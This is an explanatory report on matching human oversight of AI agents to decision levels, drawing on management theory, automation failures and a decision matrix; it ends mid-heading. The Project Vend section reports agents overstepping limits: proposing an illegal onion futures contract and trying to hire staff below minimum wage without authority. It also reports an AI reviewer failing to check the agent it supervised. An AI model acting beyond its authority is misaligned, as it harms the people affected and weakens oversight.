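# How closely to oversee AI agents that make operational and strategic decisions

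## Levels of decision and kinds of oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as placing orders or running code, over many steps. For example, an agent that keeps an office supplied might check the stock records, compare sellers, place an order, find a week later that the delivery was short, and order again. A chatbot that recommends a brand of printer paper, by contrast, is done once it replies. Each of the agent's steps involves a choice that an employee used to make, and whoever runs the agent must decide how closely people will watch those choices.

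How closely to oversee an AI agent depends a good deal on what it is deciding, which could be anything from reordering paper to taking a company out of a market it has served for thirty years. Organizations faced this problem long before they had AI agents, because they have always had to decide which matters a clerk may handle alone and which must go to the board. Much of the theory developed for human staff also applies to agents.

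In a review, someone other than the person or agent who made a decision examines it, before or after it takes effect. *Human intervention and review*, a help page for customers of the automation company Magical, describes a form of review in which the agent acts at once, the software logs what it did, and a person looks through the log within a set period. Magical recommends this for work such as reordering supplies, where people can recover from a mistake, and suggests asking whether catching the mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough.

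Authorization is permission to act, which a person may give for one decision or in advance for a whole class of decisions. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, written for users of a to-do list app, describes an automation that stops before deleting twelve completed tasks so the user can pick Delete or Cancel. A standing rule allowing the automation to delete anything completed more than a year ago would also be authorization. A user who clicks Delete without looking at the tasks has authorized the deletion without reviewing it. Review can also happen without individual authorization, as when people use Magical's log to check orders that nobody approved one by one.

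A decision's reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo its effects. An office that orders the wrong chairs may be able to cancel for free within the hour. Once the truck has left, the office has to pay return freight and wait two weeks. If the supplier custom-built the chairs, nobody will take them back. An organization can often pay for more reversibility, for instance by choosing a more expensive contract that it can cancel. A decision needs less checking beforehand if people can undo its errors cheaply.

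### Anthony's three levels

The best-known way of sorting an organization's decisions by level comes from management accounting. In *Framework for Analysis*, Robert Anthony (1964) objected that people spoke of planning and control as a single activity. He observed that surgeons can try some techniques on dogs first because dogs and humans are both mammals, but that it is a mistake to explain human behavior by conditioned reflexes just because that works for dogs. Managers make the same mistake, and it can be expensive, when they apply a method from one kind of planning to another.

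Anthony distinguished three processes:

- **Strategic planning** is deciding "on changes in the objectives of the organization", in the resources for reaching them, and in the policies for acquiring and using those resources. Examples include entering a market, buying or selling a major facility, developing a new product line and setting dividend policy.
- **Management control** is the work of making sure that the organization obtains resources and uses them effectively and efficiently toward its objectives. It takes the strategy as given. The yearly budget is the standard case.
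- **Technical control** covers activities for which someone can work out, at least approximately, the best relationship between what goes in and what comes out. Payroll, order processing and production scheduling belong here.

In a 1965 book, Anthony renamed the last of these "operational control" and described it more simply as making sure that people carry out specific tasks effectively and efficiently. Gorry and Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971) quotes that wording, and the newer name has remained in use.

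Inventory is Anthony's main example of technical control. If a manager knows or can reasonably estimate the demand for an item, the cost of storing it, the cost and time of producing it, and the loss from failing to fill an order, the manager can calculate the best stock level, and "reasonable men will agree with the results". The calculation can trigger orders automatically, and managers step in only for exceptions. Anthony compared such a system to a thermostat. Either a computer or a clerk could apply the system's rules, and the choice between them was mainly a matter of cost.

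By contrast, no device measures the quality, or even the quantity, of the advice the company's legal department provides. No formula determines how much to spend on it either, so two managers who disagree about the legal budget can't settle the matter objectively. Somebody still has to control the department, using judgment within the policies top management sets.

Anthony set out the differences between strategic planning and management control in an exhibit, from which these rows matter most for oversight:

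| | Strategic planning | Management control |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | Few | Many |
| Timing | Irregular | Regular, on a set timetable |
| Procedure | Unstructured; every problem differs | Prescribed |
| Information | More external, more about the future | More internal, more about the past |
| Product | Intangible; sets precedents | More tangible; stays within precedents |
| Judging soundness | Extremely difficult | Much less difficult |

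The last row presents the greatest difficulty for overseeing strategic decisions. Strategic estimates concern the distant future and are very uncertain. Each problem differs from the one before, so a reviewer has no series of similar cases to compare it with. The company's routine data may not help much either. Anthony pointed out that the operating costs a plant reports every month are useful for pricing and judging performance, but usually need reworking before they can inform a decision to close the plant.

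The scheme gives three levels when applied to single decisions. An operational decision is made often, within settled goals and rules, and someone can soon check its result. A management-level decision, such as a budget or a purchasing rule, concerns how to use resources within a given strategy. A strategic decision changes an organization's goals, its major resources or the policies that govern their use. Anthony put the ordinary long-range plan under management control because it mostly works out the consequences of earlier strategic decisions, so calling something a "plan" does not show which level it belongs to.

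Anthony called his classification tentative and said that each process shades into the next. Langfield-Smith went further in a 1997 review, summarized by the accounting professor James Martin, and called the separation artificial. There is some evidence that the levels describe real organizations. *An Empirical Study of a Framework for Information Systems* (1974) tested hypotheses drawn from Anthony's framework on twenty large computer systems in seven manufacturing firms around San Francisco. The systems fit the framework's pattern and had done little for top management. The sample was small, however, and the study examined what computers supported, so it does not show how anyone should oversee a decision.

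One of Anthony's assumptions no longer holds. In 1964 a computer could take over a decision only after people had reduced it to rules, so people could check any decision a machine made against those rules. Anthony saw that the range of such decisions was growing, since linear programming had already replaced the foreman's intuition in production scheduling, but he listed "Computers will make middle management obsolete" among the errors that come from confusing the levels. An AI agent can draft a departmental budget or a proposal to enter a new market although no formula exists for either, so a reviewer can no longer assume that there is a standard for checking a machine's decision.

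### Programmed decisions and the time-span of discretion

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how people in organizations solve problems, had drawn a related distinction in 1960, and Gorry and Morton quote his definitions. Decisions are programmed "to the extent that they are repetitive and routine", so that a definite procedure exists for handling them. They are nonprogrammed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential", in which case the decider has no specific procedure and must rely on general intelligence. Simon treated these as the ends of a continuum.

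Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured" because these describe the problem without implying whether a computer handles it. They defined full structure using Simon's three stages of problem solving: intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice (picking one). A problem is fully structured when rules exist for all three. For example, in simple inventory control, when stock falls below the reorder point, the system calculates the quantity with a formula and places the order. If rules cover only one or two stages, the problem is semi-structured, and a person has to use judgment for the rest.

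Anthony classified decisions by their purpose and Simon by the way people deal with them, so the two schemes may not match for a given decision. Choosing a warehouse site is strategic because it changes a company's major resources, yet much of the comparison between sites may be arithmetic. A bizarre customer complaint may be a small operational matter for which no procedure exists.

Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British metal-parts firm Glacier Metals in the 1950s, came to the subject through disputes over pay. He wanted to measure how much responsibility a job carries and chose time as the measure. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) explains the idea with a foreman who sends a new worker to buy a special wrench. The foreman can specify the size, quality, price range, shop and even the route. Each instruction removes a choice, provided the foreman can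 check whether the worker followed it. If nobody can specify the wrench unambiguously, the foreman has to send someone more experienced or go in person, because the errand then requires judgment.

A breach of instructions is easy to detect, but poor judgment is harder to spot because each lapse may be only slightly below standard. Jaques's time-span of discretion originally measured how long it took for these small shortfalls to add up to something the manager would notice. Laner and colleagues add that slightly slow work tends to be noticed earlier than slightly poor work, sometimes much earlier. They also describe a manager who assigns several tasks in sequence and reviews them late. The manager may discover substandard work when three tasks are complete and the fourth is half done, and must then either let the worker continue until the next scheduled review or stop everything to go back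 over the work. A reviewer faces the same choice, with a longer queue of tasks, when an AI agent works faster than the reviewer can read.

The time-span has a mixed record as a tool for setting pay. Laner and colleagues, who tried it in several plants in the San Francisco Bay Area, accepted that time-spans rise with rank. Among wage earners, though, competent analysts got different readings for the same jobs, and people whose jobs had equal time-spans disagreed widely about fair pay. Jaques first measured the time-span to the moment when poor judgment surfaces, but later used the target date for completing a task, partly because that moment was hard to identify. Gould, in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, measured 37 positions in four libraries and found time-spans between two weeks and eighteen months, with overlap between the levels. These problems matter little here, because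 an overseer needs only a rough estimate of how long a bad decision could go unnoticed, not a precise ranking of jobs. Jaques's first version suits that purpose better, since a task can finish on its target date and turn out years later to have been a mistake.

### Four properties that bear on oversight

Together, Anthony, Simon and Jaques identify four properties that tend to change as decisions move from operational to strategic: how often the decision occurs, how soon its result is known, whether reviewers can agree on a right answer, and whether it sets the terms for later decisions. Each property affects what an overseer can usefully do.

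When an agent places five hundred orders a month, its overseers can check a sample to estimate how often it errs and whether that rate is rising. A company that considers closing a plant twice in a decade can't estimate an error rate from those two cases, which also differ in most respects that matter. The agent's good record on orders is weak evidence of how well it would decide whether to close a plant, because the two tasks require different abilities.

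The longer a result takes to appear, the less a later review can save. Magical's 24-hour test is sensible for a duplicate order, which shows up on the next invoice, but it works only if a mistake is visible within 24 hours. If an agent chooses a market badly, the decision will look no different to a reviewer the next morning than it did the day before. When results come late, reviewers have to examine the reasoning and assumptions before the decision takes effect.

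When a reviewer disagrees with an agent, the disagreement shows that one of them made an error only if competent reviewers would agree on the right answer. Someone who checks an inventory order can redo the calculation and find that the agent ordered too much. With a legal budget, the reviewer can offer a different opinion, which may be valuable, but a second reviewer may side with the agent. Anyone who can do the calculation can therefore check an operational decision, but for a decision like the legal budget, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide and who answers for the outcome.

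Some decisions also set the terms on which people or agents make later ones. Anthony noted that an inventory system places orders automatically, but that people devise its formulas and this work is part of management control. A mistake in the formula affects every order rather than just one, and a reviewer who only compares orders with the formula won't catch it. Anthony therefore wanted managers to watch for changes in the conditions a technique depends on, even when it was running smoothly. The same problem arises one level up. People judge budgets and purchasing rules against goals set by strategic decisions, and that comparison won't reveal a mistake in the goals.

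These properties usually occur together, which makes the three levels useful shorthand, but there are exceptions. A bank may approve hundreds of loans a day under a written lending policy. These decisions are operational because they are frequent and follow rules, yet a default may take years to appear, so the bank could run a faulty approval process for a long time while appearing healthy. An overseer who knew only that lending decisions are "routine" would check them too lightly. Other schemes sort decisions by ambiguity and risk, which would catch some of these cases.

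### Level and autonomy

How much freedom an agent has in making a decision is separate from the decision's level, and engineers have studied that freedom on its own. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which deals with remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it, sets out a ten-level scale of automation that later researchers have used widely. At level 1 the human does everything. At the next three levels the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts entirely on its own.

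*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refines the scale by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system might gather information without supervision and still need approval for every action.

Neither scheme specifies what the decision is about. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, addresses this by separating three things a supervisor delegates: authority, the task's level of abstraction, and resources. Authority is how far the subordinate may act without approval, which is what Sheridan's scale measures. A more abstract task gives the subordinate more to decide. "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more open than an instruction that also names the booking site and says a nonstop flight would be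 good. Resources matter too, since a subordinate who may commit $5,000 of the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100. A supervisor can set these separately and can vary the authority within a single job. In Miller's example of an aircraft that photographs a target, the automation might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

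Abstraction is the easiest of the three to hand over by accident. A manager who tells an agent to order forty boxes of paper has delegated an operational decision, but one who tells it to reduce delivery costs has delegated any decision that would reduce them, which could include dropping a region that is expensive to serve. The instruction is short and sounds routine, and it doesn't specify where running the business ends and changing it begins.

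The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* includes the objection that scales of automation treat automation and human control as a trade-off, when a well-designed system can provide plenty of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that models from human factors research have been of little use for predicting how well people and automation perform together. The scales are therefore useful for stating what an agent may do, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether, for example, approval will catch more errors than a veto period.

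The two dimensions can combine in any way. An agent that chooses the order in which to send payment reminders may work at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale without worrying anyone. An agent that only advises on the sale of a subsidiary sits near the bottom of the scale, but its advice may deserve more scrutiny than all the reminders together. Suppose it has noticed that the subsidiary is underperforming, drawn up the possible responses and put three of them before the board, which makes the choice. The agent is at level 3, although it has carried out two of Simon's three stages by itself before the board chooses.

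## What went wrong when planning was automated

Companies let software handle ordering, forecasting and trading decades before AI agents could do this work, and court files, regulators' findings and company accounts document some of the failures. Nike, Cisco, Knight Capital and Zillow used conventional software, while AI agents made the decisions at a small shop in the offices of the AI company Anthropic.

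These cases show two patterns. In the first, a routine process goes wrong so fast that nobody can step in before the losses mount. Knight Capital is the clearest example. In the second, a company relies on forecasts meant for everyday decisions, such as how many parts to buy or what to offer for a house. The purchases add up to a strategic commitment, but nobody examines them as one. Cisco and Zillow come closest to this pattern. Nike and the shop fit these patterns less well.

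### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. On August 1, 2012, while handling 212 small orders from retail customers, the router sent out millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in 4 million trades. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought unintentionally and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold the same way. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

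After an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a piece of code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When flagged orders reached that server, it ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customers' orders that had already been filled.

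Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or stop this. A second technician could have checked the installation, but Knight had no written procedure that required it. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally did not read them when they came in. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Going over the limit did not stop the router from sending orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

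Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg on them, and they began making the same error as the eighth.

The router made only operational choices, and anyone could have checked a single child order against the customer's order. But the router was completing about 1,500 trades a second. People were watching it, and one of their interventions made things worse. Closer watching would probably have gained Knight a few minutes at best.

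The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the incident. It also faulted Knight for lacking an automatic control to stop orders once the firm's total exposure passed a preset limit. Such a control would have cut the loss short whatever the cause, while a double-check works only if the second technician notices the missing server. Knight already had reason to want this control after October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a disaster drill, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

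### Nike's shoe orders

Nike has to tell its factories what to make months before the shoes go on sale. In June 2000 it began using software from i2 Technologies to predict demand and plan production. The software ordered too many of some models and too few of others. In February 2001 Nike's chief financial officer told investors on a call that the company had over-ordered some products and had been late in ordering others that customers had already requested. *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2002) quotes the call.

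Shareholders who sued Nike alleged that it had up to $90 million of shoes that sold poorly and was short $80 million to $100 million of shoes that people wanted. The judge dismissed their complaint but let them revise it, and did not rule on whether the figures were right. eWeek reported that Nike itself estimated $80 million to $100 million in lost revenue.

Deciding how many pairs of each model to order is an operational decision, but it takes months to find out whether it was right. Nike says it had fixed the faults by November 2000, about five months after the launch, but the effects on sales and inventory lasted well into the next quarter.

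About 200 planners used the system and were in the best position to catch a bad order. According to the shareholders, managers also held weekly meetings that produced a report on whether Nike was meeting demand. If that is true, the company had plenty of review but lacked a reliable record to review. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a magazine account that draws on the shareholders' court filings, describes software that ignored some orders, duplicated others and deleted ordering data after six to eight weeks. After that, planners could not look up what they had asked each factory to make, so they had nothing to compare a suspicious delivery with.

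A poor rollout explains most of this better than a lack of supervision does. Nike installed the i2 software while still running its old systems, and adapting the two to each other slowed the software so much that recording one entry could take a minute. Some orders went into both the old system and the new one, Nike spokesmen said in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. i2 blamed Nike's customized installation. Roland Wolfram, Nike's vice president of global operations, told CIO that the i2 project had given the company a false sense of security because it was so much smaller than Nike's other software plans. More testing before the launch would probably have prevented more bad orders than checking each order more closely afterwards.

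Market conditions also contributed to Nike's poor quarter. In Nike's *Form 8-K* (2001), a notice to investors, the chief executive said the company had already expected flat results, largely because of weak shoe sales in the US. CNNfn's *Nike issues 3Q warning* (2001) attributed the drop in expected profit to that weakness alone. The chief financial officer, however, said the software trouble had caused an additional shortfall that Nike had not anticipated.

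Nike's profit was rising again by the quarter to the end of May 2001, although leftover stock was still reducing its margins, according to Leatherbiz's *Nike ‘not a footwear company alone and by itself’*. That spring it moved its short- and medium-range shoe planning to a system that relied more on actual orders and less on prediction. It kept using statistical models, but people now checked whether the results made sense. Wolfram told CIO that planners trusted the models most for reliable sellers. For new or volatile products, they relied more on their own judgment and on talking to retailers. Nike ended up reviewing forecasts more closely for less predictable products, even though every order was the same kind of operational decision.

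### Forecasts that became commitments

Cisco makes equipment that routes internet traffic. During the boom of 2000, parts were scarce and customers were waiting weeks for deliveries, so Cisco promised suppliers and contract manufacturers that it would buy large quantities of components, based on its demand forecasts. Some customers had placed the same order with several sellers, planning to keep whichever delivery came first, which made demand look higher than it was. When the boom ended, Cisco's sales fell by about 30 percent from one quarter to the next, and in the spring of 2001 it took a charge of about $2.25 billion for inventory it no longer expected to use.

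Estimating next quarter's demand for a product is routine, but promising to buy billions of dollars' worth of parts on the assumption that sales will keep growing is a strategic decision. Cisco's executives had the authority to cap those promises during the months they built up, but it is much less clear that a review would have persuaded them to. Other makers of network equipment wrote off stock in the same slump, and a board that had watched sales climb for years might well have approved the purchases. Reviewers could at least have asked how much Cisco would lose if orders fell by a third and how many of its purchases it could cancel, which the sales forecast did not cover.

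Zillow, best known for its property-listing website, ran into similar trouble with Zillow Offers, a business launched in 2018 that bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes how Zillow set its prices, according to a complaint by investors. A pricing expert adjusted the website's automatic estimate of a home's value. Computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the pricing expert.

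House prices were rising fast. A record $52 million profit in the first quarter of 2021 encouraged Zillow to speed up its buying sharply (Fortune, 2022). By the third quarter, revenue from Zillow Offers was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. But Zillow had paid more for many homes than it could expect to get back. On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter.

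An error in predicting the whole market pushed all of Zillow's offers in the same direction, so a mistake that would have cost little on one house grew more expensive with each purchase. Independent errors would largely have canceled out, because some offers would have been too high and others too low. Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes, according to the investors' complaint, and the write-downs come to as much as $32,000 per home. A reviewer who checked a sample of purchases against the pricing rules might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the forecast behind the rules. As Zillow bought faster, it risked more of its capital on that forecast.

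Zillow knew that buying homes was a strategic move when it started in 2018. In a letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) called it "a big bet" that changed the company's strategic focus. But the public record does not show whether anyone treated the much faster buying of 2021 as a new strategic decision, with its own limit on how much money could depend on the forecasts. When Zillow weighed the scale of the business, it decided to get out. The company said, as quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that Zillow Offers could make a consistent profit only at a large scale, which would take too much capital and make earnings too volatile. Zillow's leaders could have examined at least the need for capital before they sped up the buying.

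Fortune (2021) reported that Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, gave volatile price forecasting as one of the main reasons for overpaying. The investors, however, blame much of the harm on management pressure. They allege that when Zillow missed its buying targets in 2021, it started a program called Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also asked contractors to renovate homes for less, and many turned down the work, so unsold homes piled up. Zillow paused new purchases in mid-October, four to five months after the alleged increases began.

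These are allegations, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027. The parties don't seem to dispute that the manual increases happened, but their purpose and effect are still contested. According to court rulings that Zillow (2026) reproduced in a filing to the Supreme Court, the company argued only that it had not revealed the increases until later in November 2021.

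If the investors are right, people at Zillow changed the algorithm's decisions and made them worse. Managers who need to buy more houses are unlikely to catch offers that are too high, so giving them more power to review the algorithm would not have helped. Someone with no buying target might have caught the problem.

### An AI chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's model Claude. It researched products, set prices and asked Andon Labs' employees to restock the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claudius lost money, partly because Anthropic's employees talked it into selling things at a loss, notably tungsten cubes.

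In a second phase, which Anthropic reported on that December, the agents used newer models and had better tools. Claudius also got a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all of the revenue, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

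A high approval rate can mean that most of the requests were good, but Anthropic concluded that the chief executive agent, Cash, had not been much help and may have been a hindrance. The approval step added little independent judgment because Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributed to the two agents running on the same underlying model.

An employee asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed a deal for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price changed. It added that the same arrangement could work for other bulk purchases. Neither agent accounted for the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash called the deal off after another employee told them about the law.

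The onions were worth only $260, so a spending limit would have let the contract through. But the contract was a new type of commitment for the shop, and Cash was already thinking of making it a general practice, which would have been a management-level decision. Review by a second agent failed to catch the mistake, and a person caught it only because they knew something that neither agent had taken into account.

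Procedures worked better than the chief executive. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making a customer an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Claudius also couldn't make payments itself, so every purchase had to go through a person. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. It is unclear how much any one change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees were also growing tired of pestering Claudius for deals. The shop was an unusually harsh test because many customers were trying to trick Claudius, although its mistakes cost unusually little.

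After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius also tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. By 2026 Andon Labs was letting agents make hiring decisions at its own businesses, each of which had a lead agent acting as chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at a café advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers.

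The agent, Luna, chooses the staff at Andon Market, while Andon Labs formally employs them, takes on the legal obligations and guarantees their pay. This protects workers if Luna mismanages the business, but it doesn't make Luna any better at choosing people. Much like Zillow's house purchases, Luna's hiring decisions can't be judged until months later, after the staff have done the work.

### How much oversight explains

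Poor rollouts, bad data, market shocks and management pressure all contributed to these failures. None of them rules out oversight as a remedy, but they affect what kind could have worked. At Knight and Nike, people made the crucial mistakes when they installed or altered the system. Someone who reviewed only the resulting orders would have been looking in the wrong place, and at Knight would also have been far too late. Changes to such a system's code deserve closer review than any decision the code makes.

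Bad data is harder to deal with, because a reviewer who has only the software's data will tend to agree with its output. Cisco's order book accurately recorded orders that customers had placed twice, so someone had to ask the customers to discover the duplication. Nike's planners got this kind of independent information by talking to retailers about new shoes.

The record gives little reason to think that closer oversight would have predicted the market shocks. Reviewers at Cisco and Zillow would have had much the same information as the forecasters, and the companies' recent success would have made it hard to challenge the forecasts. Even without a better forecast, reviewers could still have limited how much the company stood to lose if the forecasts were wrong. But a company that holds back during a boom loses sales to competitors if the boom continues, and none of the accounts estimates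 how large that loss would have been.

Most of these records also come from people who had a reason to favor one explanation. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it looked for missing controls. Investors suing Zillow have to show that its managers misled them. Nike and i2 each had reason to blame the other. Everyone involved was also explaining a disaster after it had happened. By then the 97 e-mails at Knight were obviously important, but on an ordinary morning they would have been another batch of automated messages that nobody had time to read.

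Failures are also far more likely than successes to be recorded. A forecasting system that works well for ten years rarely attracts a lawsuit or an investigation, and an agent that deletes a company's database gets more news coverage than one that backs it up every night. Nike became a standard example of failed automation, yet its chief financial officer later credited a tighter supply chain and cleaner inventories with 75 percent of an improvement in gross profit margins, from 41.4 to 43.0 percent, according to Baseline. Good decisions that a cautious reviewer delayed or blocked are even less likely to be recorded. Five cases chosen because they went wrong can show how automated planning fails, but not how often it fails or how often closer checks would have done more harm than good.

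## Sorting an agent's decisions by level and by stakes

At Knight and at Zillow, checks on individual orders or purchases would have missed the decision that did the damage. To avoid this, an organization has to know which decisions its agent makes before it chooses how to oversee them. It can list those decisions, assign each a level, and then score each one's stakes, ambiguity and reversibility separately.

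A hypothetical British retailer sells groceries, toys and household goods. Its purchasing agent places 40,000 reorders a year, or about 110 a day, averaging £500 each and totalling £20 million. The agent also proposes 600 changes a year to supplier terms or ordering rules, about a dozen a week, and drafts six strategic proposals a year.

### Listing what the agent decides

Those three totals cover only what the retailer wants the agent to do, so the retailer also has to check the agent's permissions and logs to find out what else it can do. An agent that can edit the supplier database to correct an address may also be able to delete a supplier, even though nobody considered that part of its job.

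Older supply-chain software followed workflows people had designed in advance. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* that an agent can create, change and reorder its own tasks while it works. A list of decisions written before the agent starts will therefore miss some. The retailer could run the agent for a few weeks with a person approving every action, add any missing decisions to the list, and repeat this when the agent gets a new tool.

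The list of an agent's decisions should include its recommendations, because an agent that shows a buyer the best three of 30 suppliers has already rejected the other 27.

Trumpler and colleagues also tested a measure of autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which the companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies further up the chain and hurt those closer to the customer, where a retailer would be. The simulation is very different from a real shop, but the result gives the retailer no reason to assume that an agent orders better or worse because it works alone.

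Next, the retailer assigns a level to each decision on the list. Reordering dish soap when stock runs low is operational, changing the stock threshold that triggers the reorder is management-level, and proposing to stop selling household goods is strategic. The retailer can assign borderline cases to the higher level at first, though this will mean some unnecessary review.

### Scoring stakes, ambiguity and reversibility

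The stakes of a decision are the worst loss it could plausibly cause, whether the retailer or someone else bears it. For frequent decisions, the retailer should score both a single mistake and the same mistake repeated until somebody notices. One wrong reorder might waste a few hundred pounds, but a fault that adds 5 percent to every reorder would bring in about £19,000 of unneeded stock a week, or about £1 million in a year.

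A decision is ambiguous if competent people with the same information would often disagree about it. The retailer can test this by giving two experienced buyers the same twenty past cases and asking them to decide separately. The decision is probably a good candidate for automatic checks if the buyers agree on nineteen cases, but not if they agree on only eleven.

To score how reversible a decision is, the retailer has to ask how much of a loss it could recover and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time.

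Adding the three scores together would make some serious risks look moderate. Deleting the supplier database, for example, is clearly a mistake, so its low ambiguity score would pull down the total.

The retailer should also score each decision as if nobody were going to check it. If it rates a payment as low-stakes because a manager approves payments, and later drops the approval because of that rating, it removes the safeguard that justified the rating.

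### MIT CISR's AI Decision Matrix

In June 2026, MIT CISR, a research center at MIT's Sloan School of Management, published a simpler scheme, the AI Decision Matrix, in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly data determines the answer, and by risk, meaning the consequences of getting it wrong. The paper illustrates the four resulting types with One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

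| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting the customers who will receive a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting ideas and content for campaigns |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The researchers also divide each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, its assumptions and constraints, and what would count as success. Acting covers everything from gathering information and comparing options to authorizing and carrying out a choice. Learning means tracking the results, holding someone accountable for them and improving the process.

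The division of work between people and AI depends on the type of decision. For routine decisions, people set the frame in advance, and the AI acts and learns while a human process owner watches for patterns. Consequential decisions need limits set in advance, people to monitor the AI and handle exceptions, and a risk owner with the authority to change the system. For exploratory decisions, people and AI work out the frame together, and the people using the AI learn. For strategic decisions, executives set the frame and learn from the decisions, while the AI helps carry them out.

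One NZ's leaders decided, for example, that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer. That rule determines which customer requests an agent may handle alone and which need a person. Within such limits, agents resolve more than 60 percent of customer questions in the company's app. Every agent has a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance leader who worked with the AI team looked after it day to day.

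A decision can also change type. One NZ's marketing teams began by asking agents for campaign content, which people could correct before anyone outside the company saw it. The teams are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behavior. MIT CISR's researchers describe this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. A company that sorted its decisions only once would therefore oversee these campaigns by the wrong rules.

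The matrix is easy to use, and the three activities help guard against judging human control by who clicks "approve". But the matrix's "strategic" type differs from Anthony's level of the same name. Balancing a network's demand and capacity is difficult and risky, but it comes up repeatedly within a strategy the company has already chosen, so Anthony would probably have called it management control. The matrix also combines the size of a loss with how hard it is to reverse, which makes it difficult to classify a £60,000 order that the retailer can cancel for free, or a £600 order that it can't cancel at all.

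The matrix is based on about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The researchers did not measure outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether companies that sort decisions this way make fewer or less serious mistakes. The executives described their own companies' projects, and the One NZ account draws partly on material that the company approved. That account's figures cover speed and volume. For instance, an agent cut the time needed to select a campaign's audience by 60 percent, but MIT CISR gives no figure for how often the agent selected the wrong people. Marketing staff still review those audiences before a campaign starts, even though the decision counts as routine.

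### Eight of the retailer's decisions

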